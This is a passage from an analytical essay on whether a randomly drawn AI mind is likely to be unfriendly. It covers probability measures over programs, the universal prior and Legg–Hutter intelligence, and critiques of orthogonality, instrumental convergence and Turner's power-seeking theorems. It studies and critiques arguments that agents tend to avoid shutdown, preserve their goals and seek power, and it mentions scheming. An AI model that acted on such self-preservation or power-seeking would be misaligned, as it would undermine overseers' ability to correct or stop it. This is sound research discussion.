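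The friendly share depends on the programming language even if minds are listed by the size of their numbers, as Yampolskiy lists them, rather than in contrived orders like these, because the language determines each mind's number. Suppose each program ends with the mind's favourite number in binary, and in one language the part before it is seven bits shorter for the friendly mind than for the unfriendly one. At every program length with room for both, the friendly mind has seven more bits for its favourite number, so there are 2⁷ = 128 friendly variants for each unfriendly one, and the friendly share approaches 128/129, or about 99%. A language that gives the unfriendly mind the shorter program reverses this. In either language, listing programs in numerical order finds all of these minds.

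### Cutting the list off

Nobody will build an infinitely long mind, so a defender can cap the length, as Yudkowsky did. Only finitely many strings then remain, so they can again be given equal weights. Yampolskiy mentions a natural cap, since the largest mind that anyone could embody may be the one at the physical limits of computation.

A cap answers the impossibility proof, but it doesn't help with the choice of language, because the ratio of 128 to 1 is the same under any large enough cap. It also affects what a typical mind is like, because about half of all strings up to a given length have exactly that length, and 99.9% are within ten bits of it. In the favourite-number families, a mind drawn from the capped list will therefore almost certainly have a favourite number about as long as the cap allows.

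The exact cap may matter, because the shares may not converge as it rises. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) studied a much simpler property, whether a program ever halts. They used optimal machines, which express every output as briefly as any other machine could, to within a fixed number of bits. They proved that the share of programs up to n bits that halt has no limit as n grows.

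What most programs do also depends on the design of the machine. According to *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, the share of programs of a given length that halt stays above zero on an ordinary universal Turing machine. On a machine whose programs must mark their own end, it shrinks towards zero as length increases. Bienvenu and colleagues also describe a result that most Turing machines fall off the tape rather quickly if it has an end on one side, which is a product of the tape's design rather than a general feature of computation.

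The share of minds that are friendly might settle to a limit even though the share of programs that halt doesn't, but someone would have to show it. Giving shorter programs more weight is another way to handle an infinite list, and it also requires choosing a programming language.

### Are most minds cleverer than humans?

In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) ask whether enhanced or very long-lived people would run out of things to enjoy. They treat the space of minds as the set of all possible cognitive algorithms and note that human minds can perform only a limited number of these. They conclude from this that most possible minds are more intelligent than human ones.

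However, an algorithm that no human can perform need not be clever. It could be a terrible way to do long division that is too long for anyone to memorise. "Majority" also has no definite meaning for an infinite set without a measure, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy don't state one. With the favourite-number method, we can make infinitely many variants of a mind that is duller than any human, and infinitely many of one that is brighter. Dull minds can make up 1% of the list or 99%, depending on how we interleave the two groups.

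The conclusion would follow if each level of intelligence had equal weight. Suppose that intelligence comes in numbered levels with no top, and that the cleverest human is at level 100. Then 99.99% of the first million levels are above us, and the percentage keeps rising as we include more. Perhaps the paper's argument relies on something like this. But this weighting treats a level with one mind the same as a level with a trillion, so it isn't a count of minds, and nothing in the paper supports it over the alternatives. The paper is more careful about fun itself, and says it can't prove that the space of fun is infinite, because the number of cases in which some mind enjoys some piece of information might be finite.

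At the end of *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy proposes a new field called intellectology, which would study how minds are distributed along the number line and how probability is distributed over the design space. He expects the field to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such minds in charge of people. He may be right, but his prediction depends on a probability distribution that no one has chosen yet.

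### Sloman's alternative to counting

In 1984, Sloman proposed comparing systems instead of sorting them into minds and non-minds. As Yampolskiy describes it, Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain those abilities by how the systems work. He thought the space of these systems had many discontinuities rather than a single division in two. He distinguished systems by, for example, whether they can model others, make logical inferences, reprogram themselves or delay their goals.

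Sloman (2002) argues in *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* that words like "consciousness" and "emotion" refer to ill-defined clusters of capabilities, and that it is pointless to ask which definition is correct. An insect may only react to triggers, while other animals can also consider possible futures, and some can monitor their own thinking. A flea's awareness is therefore very different from a chimpanzee's.

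If we follow this advice, the question "What share of minds is unfriendly?" has no answer, because there is no total to divide by. We can instead ask what share of systems with a stated capability, such as modelling other agents, is unfriendly. This makes clear which systems we are counting, but we still need a measure over them.

Counting types of system instead makes equal weights possible, because fifteen yes-or-no distinctions give a finite number of combinations (2¹⁵ = 32,768), but the resulting probabilities don't depend on what the properties are. If we add a sixteenth question, whether the system is friendly, and treat every combination as possible, exactly half of the types are friendly. The same calculation gives 50% for any other property we add, such as a fondness for the number 42. For a better estimate, we would have to find out which combinations can occur and how common each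 one is among the systems that people build.

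## Minds weighted by the length of their programs

The programs on an endless list can't all be equally likely, but each can have some chance of being picked. One way to do this is to start a universal Turing machine with a blank program tape and toss a fair coin each time the machine needs another bit, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. When the machine finishes, the bits it has read are its program. The chance of tossing a particular program of k bits is 1/2 multiplied by itself k times, or 2⁻ᵏ. A given 10-bit program comes up about once in a thousand attempts, and a given 30-bit program about once in a billion.

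There are infinitely many programs, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, because no complete program is the beginning of another. If 101 is a program, the machine stops reading after those three bits, so 1010 and 1011 can't be programs. Each sequence of coin tosses therefore begins with at most one program. In a language whose programs are 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to exactly 1. In most languages the total is lower, because some sequences of tosses start a computation that never finishes. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, derives the measure the same way for a tape with three symbols, where each extra symbol divides the probability by three.

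Although the coin treats all runs of tosses equally, it gives much more weight to behaviours that short programs can produce. A behaviour that needs 10 bits gets about a million times as much weight as one that needs 30, just as shorter programs had more strings in the 20-bit example. Several programs can produce the same behaviour, in which case we add their probabilities. By the coding theorem, this total is within a constant factor of the shortest program's probability. A behaviour's weight is therefore roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Researchers call this measure the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964.

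The universal prior limits the total weight of Yampolskiy's favourite-number copies, so the order in which we list them no longer matters. Suppose the program for a mind consists of k bits followed by its favourite number. The infinitely many variants together weigh at most 2⁻ᵏ, because that is the chance that k coin tosses produce the k bits they share.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds the universal prior interesting but far from established. He thinks the best argument for favouring short programs is that in the long run we have to. At most a million programs can each have a probability of one in a million, so beyond some length every program must be less likely than that. But this constraint is weak, because it allows longer programs to be more likely up to any finite length, and every mind that anyone builds will have a finite length. Halving the weight for each extra bit is therefore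 an additional assumption.

### The typical mind under three criteria

If any program counts as a mind, the typical mind is trivial. In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) surveyed all 26.6 trillion Turing machines with five states and two symbols, using symmetries to avoid running every one. They gave each machine equal weight, as an approximation to the universal prior. Most of the machines never halt. A machine's first instruction has 22 possible forms. Two make the machine write one symbol and halt, and four keep it in its starting state for ever, moving along a blank tape. The first instruction alone therefore makes 6/22 of the machines, or 27%, trivial.

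A mind doesn't have to halt, and an assistant that stopped for good after one answer would be of little use. But a program can also run for ever without doing anything useful, such as one that only moves a machine along a blank tape. Programs that do a lot of work and then stop are also unusual. Assuming that running times follow some computable probability distribution, *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* shows how to calculate, for any chosen probability, a time after which a program that is still running has less than that probability of ever stopping. Under this criterion, then, the typical mind has no aims that could be good or bad for anyone.

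A performance test excludes these programs. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg studied programs that look at a sequence of bits and guess the next one. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Running any such predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess produces a sequence that it always gets wrong. The program that does this is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long.

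Legg also showed that little more than n bits is enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and copies one whose output fits the sequence so far. Nearly all of its length is a single number, the count of those programs that go on producing output for ever. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant. It contains no specific knowledge of people, physics or chess, because that would make the program longer. Adding fifty bits of such knowledge would reduce its weight by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion.

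So the simplest strong performers are general learners that search by brute force. To turn one into an agent, we have to add a goal, and shorter goals get more weight because they add less to the program's length. We also have to ignore how slow it is, since the universal prior weights programs by length and not by running time. If the test requires an answer within a second, Legg's predictor fails, and most of the weight among the programs that pass goes to longer ones with useful shortcuts. The gigantic table of stored responses is fast enough to pass, but each entry adds to its length, so it has almost no weight.

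The third criterion counts anything that behaves like a person, so most of the weight goes to the shortest program that produces that behaviour, which may not describe anybody's brain. Schmidhuber points out that a program that computes all possible universes is very short, and usually much shorter than a program that computes just one, because it doesn't have to specify which one. If our universe is computable, everyone we know is somewhere in the output. But to get a particular person who answers our questions, we have to add directions for finding them and passing the questions in. Those directions could be very long, and a compact model of human psychology might be shorter.

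Another possibility is an actor, a planner with some other goal that behaves like a person because this is useful. The program for an actor that has never observed people must contain everything needed for person-like behaviour as well as the actor's own goal, so we should expect it to be longer than a straightforward imitation. An actor that can learn how people behave by watching them could be shorter. Even if imitations have most of the weight, they needn't be friendly, since there is no obvious reason why kind people should have shorter descriptions than cruel ones.

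### The price of human values

Unlike the argument from sheer size, the universal prior gives a reason to think that unfriendly minds carry most of the weight. Arbital's *Complexity of value* says that the things we want AIs to want have high Kolmogorov complexity. This goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that capable agents with other goals are possible. Arbital notes that if an AI that pursues human values were scarcely more complex than one that makes diamonds, building a nice AI might not be especially hard. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* concludes that a random artificial general intelligence is highly unlikely to maximise human values, because their Kolmogorov complexity is high.

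Suppose two minds use the same learning and planning machinery, but one has the simplest goal that passes the performance test and the other has human values. If human values need b more bits than the simplest goal, the mind with human values has 2⁻ᵇ times the weight of the other. With b = 100, this is about 8 in 10³¹. A hundred bits can encode only about a dozen characters of ordinary text, so if human values would fill a book, the number would be far smaller.

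This compares one friendly goal with one unfriendly goal, and a full calculation would have to include all the others. Including the other simple goals would lower the odds of a friendly mind, but including friendly variants would raise them, since an AI could be good for people without having exactly our values. A thousand acceptable variants of about the same length would multiply the odds by a thousand. The thesis that value is fragile implies that there are few such variants. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* compares this to a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Even a billion variants would make little difference when b is 100.

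A better reply is that the program can contain an instruction to find out what people want and do that, so it doesn't need to contain human values itself. The mind can learn the details from what people say, write and choose, and what it learns later doesn't count towards the program's length. Arbital's formulation of the thesis allows this, because it rules out only solutions that are both simple and "non-meta", and an instruction to find out what people want is a meta solution.

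Suppose such an instruction needs only 20 bits more than the simplest goal. The relative weight is then 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. That is about 10²⁴ times larger than 8 in 10³¹, so the amount of detail in human values doesn't by itself determine how likely a friendly mind is. But one in a million is still a very small chance, and even three extra bits would leave the friendly mind with one chance in nine against a single rival.

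Twenty bits may also be too few. Choosing one item from a list of about a million takes 20 bits, so if a mind already has a million concepts and one of them is "what people want", 20 bits can pick it out as the goal. But 20 bits can also pick out any of the others, such as "what people say they want" or "what the person holding the controls wants". Some of these might be good enough, but many would not. The universal prior also weighs the program before it has learned anything, so the instruction has to identify a concept that the mind doesn't have yet.

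People's behavior doesn't fully reveal what they want, either. Someone on a diet who eats a cake may want the cake more than the diet, or may want the diet more and be weak-willed. Both explanations fit the behavior, so a mind needs a rule for choosing between them. It also needs rules for whose wishes count and whether it may change people's wishes to make them easier to satisfy. Each of these rules adds bits to the instruction. The instruction could still be far shorter than a full list of human values, but we don't know how much longer it is than the simplest goal, and the probability depends entirely on that difference.

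### Changing the language

These lengths also depend on the programming language. The usual reassurance is the invariance theorem: for any two universal machines, there is a constant c such that no object's Kolmogorov complexity differs by more than c bits between them. Since the first machine is universal, some program makes it imitate the second. With that program placed in front of any program for the second machine, the first machine gives the same output. This adds only the length of the imitating program, which is the same for every object. The universal priors for two machines therefore differ by at most a constant factor, which Schmidhuber describes as the probability of guessing a compiler, a program that translates one language into another.

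Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines, but Soler-Toscano and colleagues point out that it can be arbitrarily large and can greatly affect short strings. Both can be right, because a thousand-bit translator is negligible next to a trillion-bit program but much larger than a 20-bit difference between two goals.

The invented lengths in this table show how a change of language can reverse the result.

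| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simplest goal | 50 bits | 60 bits |
| Instruction to do what people want | 70 bits | 40 bits |
| Weight of the second relative to the first | about 1 in a million | about a million to 1 |

No length changes by more than 30 bits, so both columns are compatible with an invariance constant c of 30. In general, one length can rise by c while the other falls by c, so a gap between them can be reversed if it is less than 2c bits. Even the 100-bit gap is safe from reversal only if c is 50 or less, and a translator between two quite different languages could easily be longer than 50 bits.

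The theorem is more helpful for prediction, the purpose Solomonoff designed his prior for. A predictor that starts with a poorly suited language makes a limited number of extra mistakes, and then the evidence corrects it. We have no stream of evidence when we use the prior to say what a random mind would be like. We could look at the AIs that people have built, but then we would be learning about the process that produces them, and the original weights would matter less and less.

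Carlsmith makes a similar complaint about using the universal prior to predict what we will observe. A finite error can still be huge. For any prediction, even that a desk is about to turn into an elephant, we could rig a machine so that it has the shortest program. Allowing only simple or natural machines would require us to know already what "simple" means, which the theory was supposed to tell us. He adds that other ways of choosing starting probabilities have many of the same problems. He is right, but that doesn't make the numbers in the table more reliable.

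### When the test uses the same weights

The performance test can depend on the language too. *Universal Intelligence* turns Legg's informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

**Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments e, of 2^(−K(e)) × V(π, e)**

Here π (pi) is the agent, and e is a computable environment, such as a game or a simulated world, that gives the agent rewards adding up to at most 1. V(π, e) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K(e) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The score Υ (upsilon) adds up the agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits can add at most about a thousandth to the score, and one of 30 bits at most about a billionth.

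Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it only plays chess. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward does better. AIXI has the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a human would do. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

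To use the formula to decide what counts as a mind, we choose a threshold and count everything that scores above it. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines are simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by performance but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, as a reason for these weights.

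*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the effect can be as large as the scale allows, even for AIXI. One of its constructions uses an environment that depends only on the agent's first action. One action leads to the maximum reward for ever, which the paper calls heaven, and the other to no reward for ever, which it calls hell. The prior gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and divides the rest among all the others, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action. With a pass mark of 0.5, we would count an agent as a mind if it happened to start with the right action, and we would exclude AIXI if its first action under its original prior were the wrong one.

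Another construction, the dogmatic prior, can be built around any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing. It gives a high probability to a world that seems normal while the agent follows the policy but sends the agent to hell if it ever deviates. An agent that always obeys never gets evidence against this, so AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects a little reward from doing so. When the task is to predict bits, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI get only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. Leike and Hutter conclude that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum on another machine's scale, and that any computable policy scores close to the maximum on some machine's scale. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third bad prior, which stops AIXI-tl, a limited version of AIXI, from taking any action.

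Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind these priors as unnatural, but a rule that each machine must be able to imitate a standard one with a short translator would not exclude them all. A dogmatic machine that makes AIXI follow a given policy whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.001 can imitate the standard machine with only about 10 extra bits. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends partly on how complex the policy is, and doing nothing is a very simple policy. The rule also requires choosing a standard machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by looking for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they imitate each other, but found that none exists.

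Exploration helps with part of the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that an agent that tries more actions is less vulnerable to a bad prior, because it can discover that the hell its prior predicts isn't there. This improves the agent, but the score still depends on the machine because the weights in the formula stay the same.

If we use the universal prior as the measure and the Legg–Hutter score as the criterion, the choice of machine, or programming language, affects both the weights and which programs we count. The two effects may reinforce each other. In a language that makes people easy to describe, an instruction to do what people want is shorter, so friendly minds get more weight. Environments full of people are also simpler, so they count for more in the score, and agents that can't deal with people are more likely to score too low to count. A language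 suited to describing crystals would favour diamond-makers and the environments in which they do well. To defend either result, we would need a reason for choosing the language that doesn't depend on the result we want.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose has the more basic objection that this prior doesn't describe neural networks. She sees no reason why arguments about random Turing machine programs should apply to them. She accepts that networks favour some kinds of simple function, but would be shocked if this had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. She also objects to calling the universal prior a form of indifference, since it strongly favours short programs. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger has nevertheless used the prior in reply to an argument by Belrose and Quintin Pope about whether trained models would be schemers.

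Belrose's objection is a strong one against using the universal prior as a forecast. The simplest strong predictors under that prior, such as Legg's, run vast numbers of programs in parallel and may take longer than the age of the universe to give an answer. A standard neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of output, so it can't carry out such a search in a single pass. Gradient descent also changes a network's parameters in small steps, so it can't reach a very short program unless a series of small improvements leads there. The universal prior may still resemble training in some respects, and researchers have measured how strongly networks favour simple functions. But the prior halves a program's weight for each extra bit because it treats the bits as coin tosses, and AIs are not made by choosing bits at random.

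## A capable agent with a randomly drawn goal

People who talk about random minds often mean agents with randomly drawn goals rather than random programs. These agents all have the same excellent planner and differ only in their goals. Since every agent is capable, this excludes the idle programs that dominated the measures over all software. But we still need a measure over goals, and we have to assume that a goal can be separated from the rest of the mind.

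### What the orthogonality thesis covers

The usual source for that assumption is Bostrom's 2012 paper. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an agent with silly goals can still be intelligent. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this was irrational, but the man could still plan superbly, so he could be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

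There are some exceptions. A very unintelligent mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wants to be stupid and can modify itself may not stay intelligent for long.

The graph doesn't show which agents are common. Suppose there are only two levels of intelligence, clever and dim, and two kinds of goal, kind and cruel. All four combinations could be possible even if 97% of the minds people build are clever and kind, and the other three combinations account for 1% each. A clever mind would then be kind with probability 97/98, or about 99%. If we swap "kind" and "cruel", the probability falls to about 1%, but the orthogonality thesis is true in both cases. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence the goal we want. He does think it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with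 human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, which depends on how complex human values are.

MIRI claims that a superintelligence would take resources whatever its goals were. This is one case of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as staying in existence and keeping their present goals, because these help with almost any final goal. An AI that wants to count the sand on a beach can't finish if someone switches it off. Bostrom allows that an agent might sometimes change its own goals, for example so that others will trust its promises. He still expects convergence over "a wide range" of goals, but to turn that into a probability we have to say how goals are distributed.

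### One end state against three

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, expressed the idea mathematically using Markov decision processes. These are simplified worlds with a set of states and a set of actions, where the effect of an action depends only on the current state. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They held the world fixed and asked how many reward functions would make a particular action the best one.

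In a small example, an agent is at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches state A and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it chooses B, C or D and stays there forever. It maximizes its average reward in the long run, so only the final state matters. We draw a reward for each of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

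1. The four end states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so each has it with probability 1/4.
2. Going left is best only if A has the highest reward, which has probability 1/4.
3. Going right is best if B, C or D has it, which has probability 3/4.

The result is the same whether the distribution is flat or bell-shaped. With 999 end states on the right, the probability would be 99.9%. If A is the state of being shut down and the agent is still running in the others, most goals drawn this way favour staying on. But this depends on the agent's patience, because an agent that cared only about its next step would compare A with the junction, and each would be better for half of the goals.

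Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there (leaving out the reward for the state itself, which the agent can't control). If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, because the agent has no choice there. The junction has a power of 3/4, the expected value of the highest of three draws. This equals the probability above only by coincidence, since drawing rewards from a bell curve would change the power but not the probability.

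In this example, the choice that gives the agent more power is also better for most goals, but this isn't always true. In another of the paper's examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

### Rearranging the rewards

The general theorems don't need independent rewards. There are 24 ways to assign any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, to A, B, C and D. The largest number goes to A in 6 of them and to B, C or D in the other 18, so going right is best three times as often. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit.

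The symmetry condition is that the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other. In the example, swapping the labels of A and B turns the only option on the left into one of the options on the right. The same swap turns any reward function that favours going left into one that favours going right, and it never turns two different reward functions into the same one. So at most half of the reward functions in any orbit favour going left. A similar argument covers groups of end states and cycles for agents that care about long-run average reward. A shutdown state that the agent can't leave is usually only one of many places it could end up, so most rearrangements of a reward function favour avoiding shutdown.

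"Most" here still depends on a measure. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they weight every rearrangement equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. The table shows how the example, in which A is shutdown, changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance that avoiding shutdown is best |
|---|---:|
| All four end states are equally likely to have the highest reward | 75% |
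| The same, but shutdown counts as nine different states | 25% |
| Shutdown has a 90% chance of having the highest reward | 10% |
| Only shutdown has any reward | 0% |

In the second row, we distinguish nine ways of being shut down, perhaps by what was on the screen at the time. The machine is the same, but there are now twelve end states, and the agent is still running in only three of them. We could equally well describe the running states in more detail and push the percentage back up.

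The third row describes developers who try to make their system accept shutdown and usually succeed. The theorem still holds, because for every distribution that favours A, three rearranged ones favour B, C or D just as strongly. But the developers are using the one that favours A, so the other three don't matter to them. Turner and colleagues similarly point out that we know designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

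### Agents that don't find the best plan

Real systems rarely find the best possible policy, so Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. It applies to any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function or a dial. Suppose that whenever a setting leads the procedure to choose from group A, we can rearrange that setting in n ways that lead it to choose from group B. If no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting, then within each orbit (the set of all rearrangements of a given setting), at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

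Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man and has three outcomes: death by ghost, a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and death is best in only two. A procedure can also be retargetable without maximising anything. One of their examples is a procedure with a six-position dial that chooses death only at position 1. A procedure that chooses death at every setting isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

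They also studied *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. At the start, the player can go down or take one of four other actions. If a procedure picks the action with the highest reward, it will choose one of those four under at least four times as many reward settings as it will choose going down. Over a thousand steps, the player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it, so leaving is the better choice under most reward functions defined on the final screen. An older learning algorithm, DQN, never gets out of the first room under any reward of the kind they consider, so changing the reward can't redirect it elsewhere. Go-Explore explores much better and probably can be redirected. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that advanced training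 will therefore produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function.

"Most settings" is meant in the mathematical sense here, and the settings it covers are a very strange collection. If we shuffled the rewards used to train a coding assistant, nearly all the results would reward gibberish, and no company would train on them. We would need to know how many of the settings people would actually choose lead to power-seeking. That could still be a lot, because staying switched on helps with most useful jobs. Turner and Tadepalli point out that we would want a robot map-maker to avoid being deactivated, so some of this behaviour is compatible with an AI that is on our side.

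Turner has since become one of the harshest critics of these results. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the first paper, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the post treats the reward function as a goal that the agent adopts, when in practice rewards control how strongly each piece of experience changes the network's parameters. What the trained network will aim for, if anything, is a separate question. The note said that the 2022 paper treated rewards more realistically. By 2024 he dismissed both papers, joking that he was an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he had written two papers on them.

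The mathematics still holds. If someone built a planner and typed a reward function into it, the theorems would apply to that planner, provided its world had the right symmetries. But even then we would need to know which reward functions people type in.

### What philosophers found

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that rationality would bias her toward leaving less to chance, preserving her present desires, and keeping more choices open for later. These tendencies only partly match Bostrom's list. In a draft of the paper, Gallow concluded that we shouldn't think Sia more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival, cognitive enhancement or acquisition of resources.

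The fork example helps explain why. Suppose a lottery decides whether an agent that goes right ends up at B, C or D. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, going right is now better exactly half the time, because its whole advantage came from being able to choose later. Uncertainty can also be a disadvantage. If an agent has two options with certain outcomes and a third that is a coin toss between two other outcomes, the coin toss is best only 7/24 of the time (29%), rather than a third. Its value is an average of two draws, and averages are less likely to be extreme. Gaining resources usually opens up more choices but also leaves more to chance. Gallow wrote in an online discussion that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

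Critics in that discussion had two good objections. One was that a model of a single decision leaves out the main point of instrumental convergence, which is to put yourself in a better position for later decisions. The other was that Gallow treats the value of each possible world as independent of the others, when we should expect similar worlds to have similar values. An agent that loves a world with a million paperclips will presumably like one with 999,999. Gallow answered that, apart from the distribution over desires, his model was standard expected utility theory, and he asked people who disliked that distribution which one they would use. Bostrom's defenders need to answer this too, because without a distribution they can't say what "most goals" favour.

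Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates two claims that Bostrom treats as one. The first is that certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Speaking ten languages would help with most human ambitions, but very few people try to learn ten languages, because it takes years and they have better uses for the time. Similarly, an AI might not seek power over humanity, even if power would help it, if the attempt would take too many resources or probably fail. A much more capable AI might gain power easily, but then the argument depends on the AI's situation as well as its goals.

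*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects that we first need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. It considers accounts based on raising the probability of success or on how well an action fits the goal, and argues that neither supports the dangerous version of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes one item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. But Gallow did find a bias towards preserving desires, so the sceptics disagree about which items to remove.

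In 2025 the philosopher Christian Tarsney argued that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but that it may not help us predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about what it wants. He thought the idea would be more predictive for agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. This seems right to me. If one option includes everything the other offers and more, we hardly need to know the agent's goal, but most choices aren't like that.

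### Is there a goal to draw?

All of this assumes that a mind has a goal we could replace without changing its abilities. Carlsmith describes this picture as a "goal-achieving engine" with a "goal slot". In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) call the view behind it goal realism, which holds that goals are fundamental in explaining what a system does. They prefer goal reductionism, which holds that a system learns many habits that different situations activate, and that talk about its goals just summarises the resulting behaviour.

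The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested that the principle of indifference should apply only to the most fundamental variables in an explanation. Under this rule, we could spread probability evenly over goals and then work out the behaviour if goals explain behaviour, but not if they only summarise it. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's rule, but they think people who count goals are implicitly relying on something like it.

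Their first argument is that goal slots are inefficient. A machine that can switch to any goal immediately has to keep information irrelevant to its present goal in case that goal changes. It also has to give up shortcuts that work only for its usual task. Training a whole network for one job generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts, so they don't expect training to separate engine and goal cleanly. This is a good reason to doubt that a specialised system has a goal slot. It is a weaker reason for a general assistant, which has to be flexible because people ask it to do thousands of different things every day.

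Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner goal wouldn't settle how a system behaves. In their example, a language model suggests N plans for a hospital operation, a classifier estimates how likely each is to end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. We might say that the system's goal is to avoid lawsuits. But if N is enormous, they expect it to find plans that the classifier wrongly scores as low-risk, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because the classifier was trained on ordinary medical plans, and nothing in that training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.

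The example shows that a component's label can mislead us about what the whole system will do, but it doesn't show that the component is irrelevant. A hospital that never operates is of little use to its patients, and we can predict its endless cleaning quite well from the description "find whatever gets the lowest score from this classifier".

Their frog example comes from another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, who used it to attack the theory of natural selection. A frog snaps at flies, which are also little black dots. Where nearly all the black dots are flies, a frog that aims at dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies, so selection can't favour either aim. Belrose and Pope think the problem lies in Fodor's assumption that the frog must have an exact inner target. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave in the right way in situations they are likely to meet, and Belrose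 and Pope think training has the same easier task with AIs.

Belrose and Pope are probably right about frogs, but the difference between flies and dots matters when a frog encounters black pellets, because swallowing them is a problem however we describe its target. They accept that a goal can't change without behaviour changing in some possible situation, which may be one nobody has tested. They also say it is an open question which learned patterns will dominate when an AI meets something unfamiliar. So a reductionist can worry about the same behaviour as a realist, without attributing it to a hidden goal.

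Realists can fairly reply that a short description of a goal often predicts a capable agent's behavior better than a long list of its habits. Suppose you play chess against a very strong program. You could learn that it castles early and tends to keep its bishops, but this wouldn't help much in a position it has never reached. If you assume that it is trying to win, you still can't predict its next move, but you can predict that you will lose. This works because the program is good at chess. For a beginner who forgets how bishops move, the list of habits may be more useful.

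However, "it is trying to win" predicts a chess program's moves whether or not a separate part of the program represents winning. The program could search future positions for a win, or it could be a trained network that chooses strong moves without any such part. And the goal may predict behaviour only within the game, since a chess program doesn't try to stop you from closing the laptop. We can therefore think that goals are real enough to be useful without thinking that we can replace one with another drawn at random.

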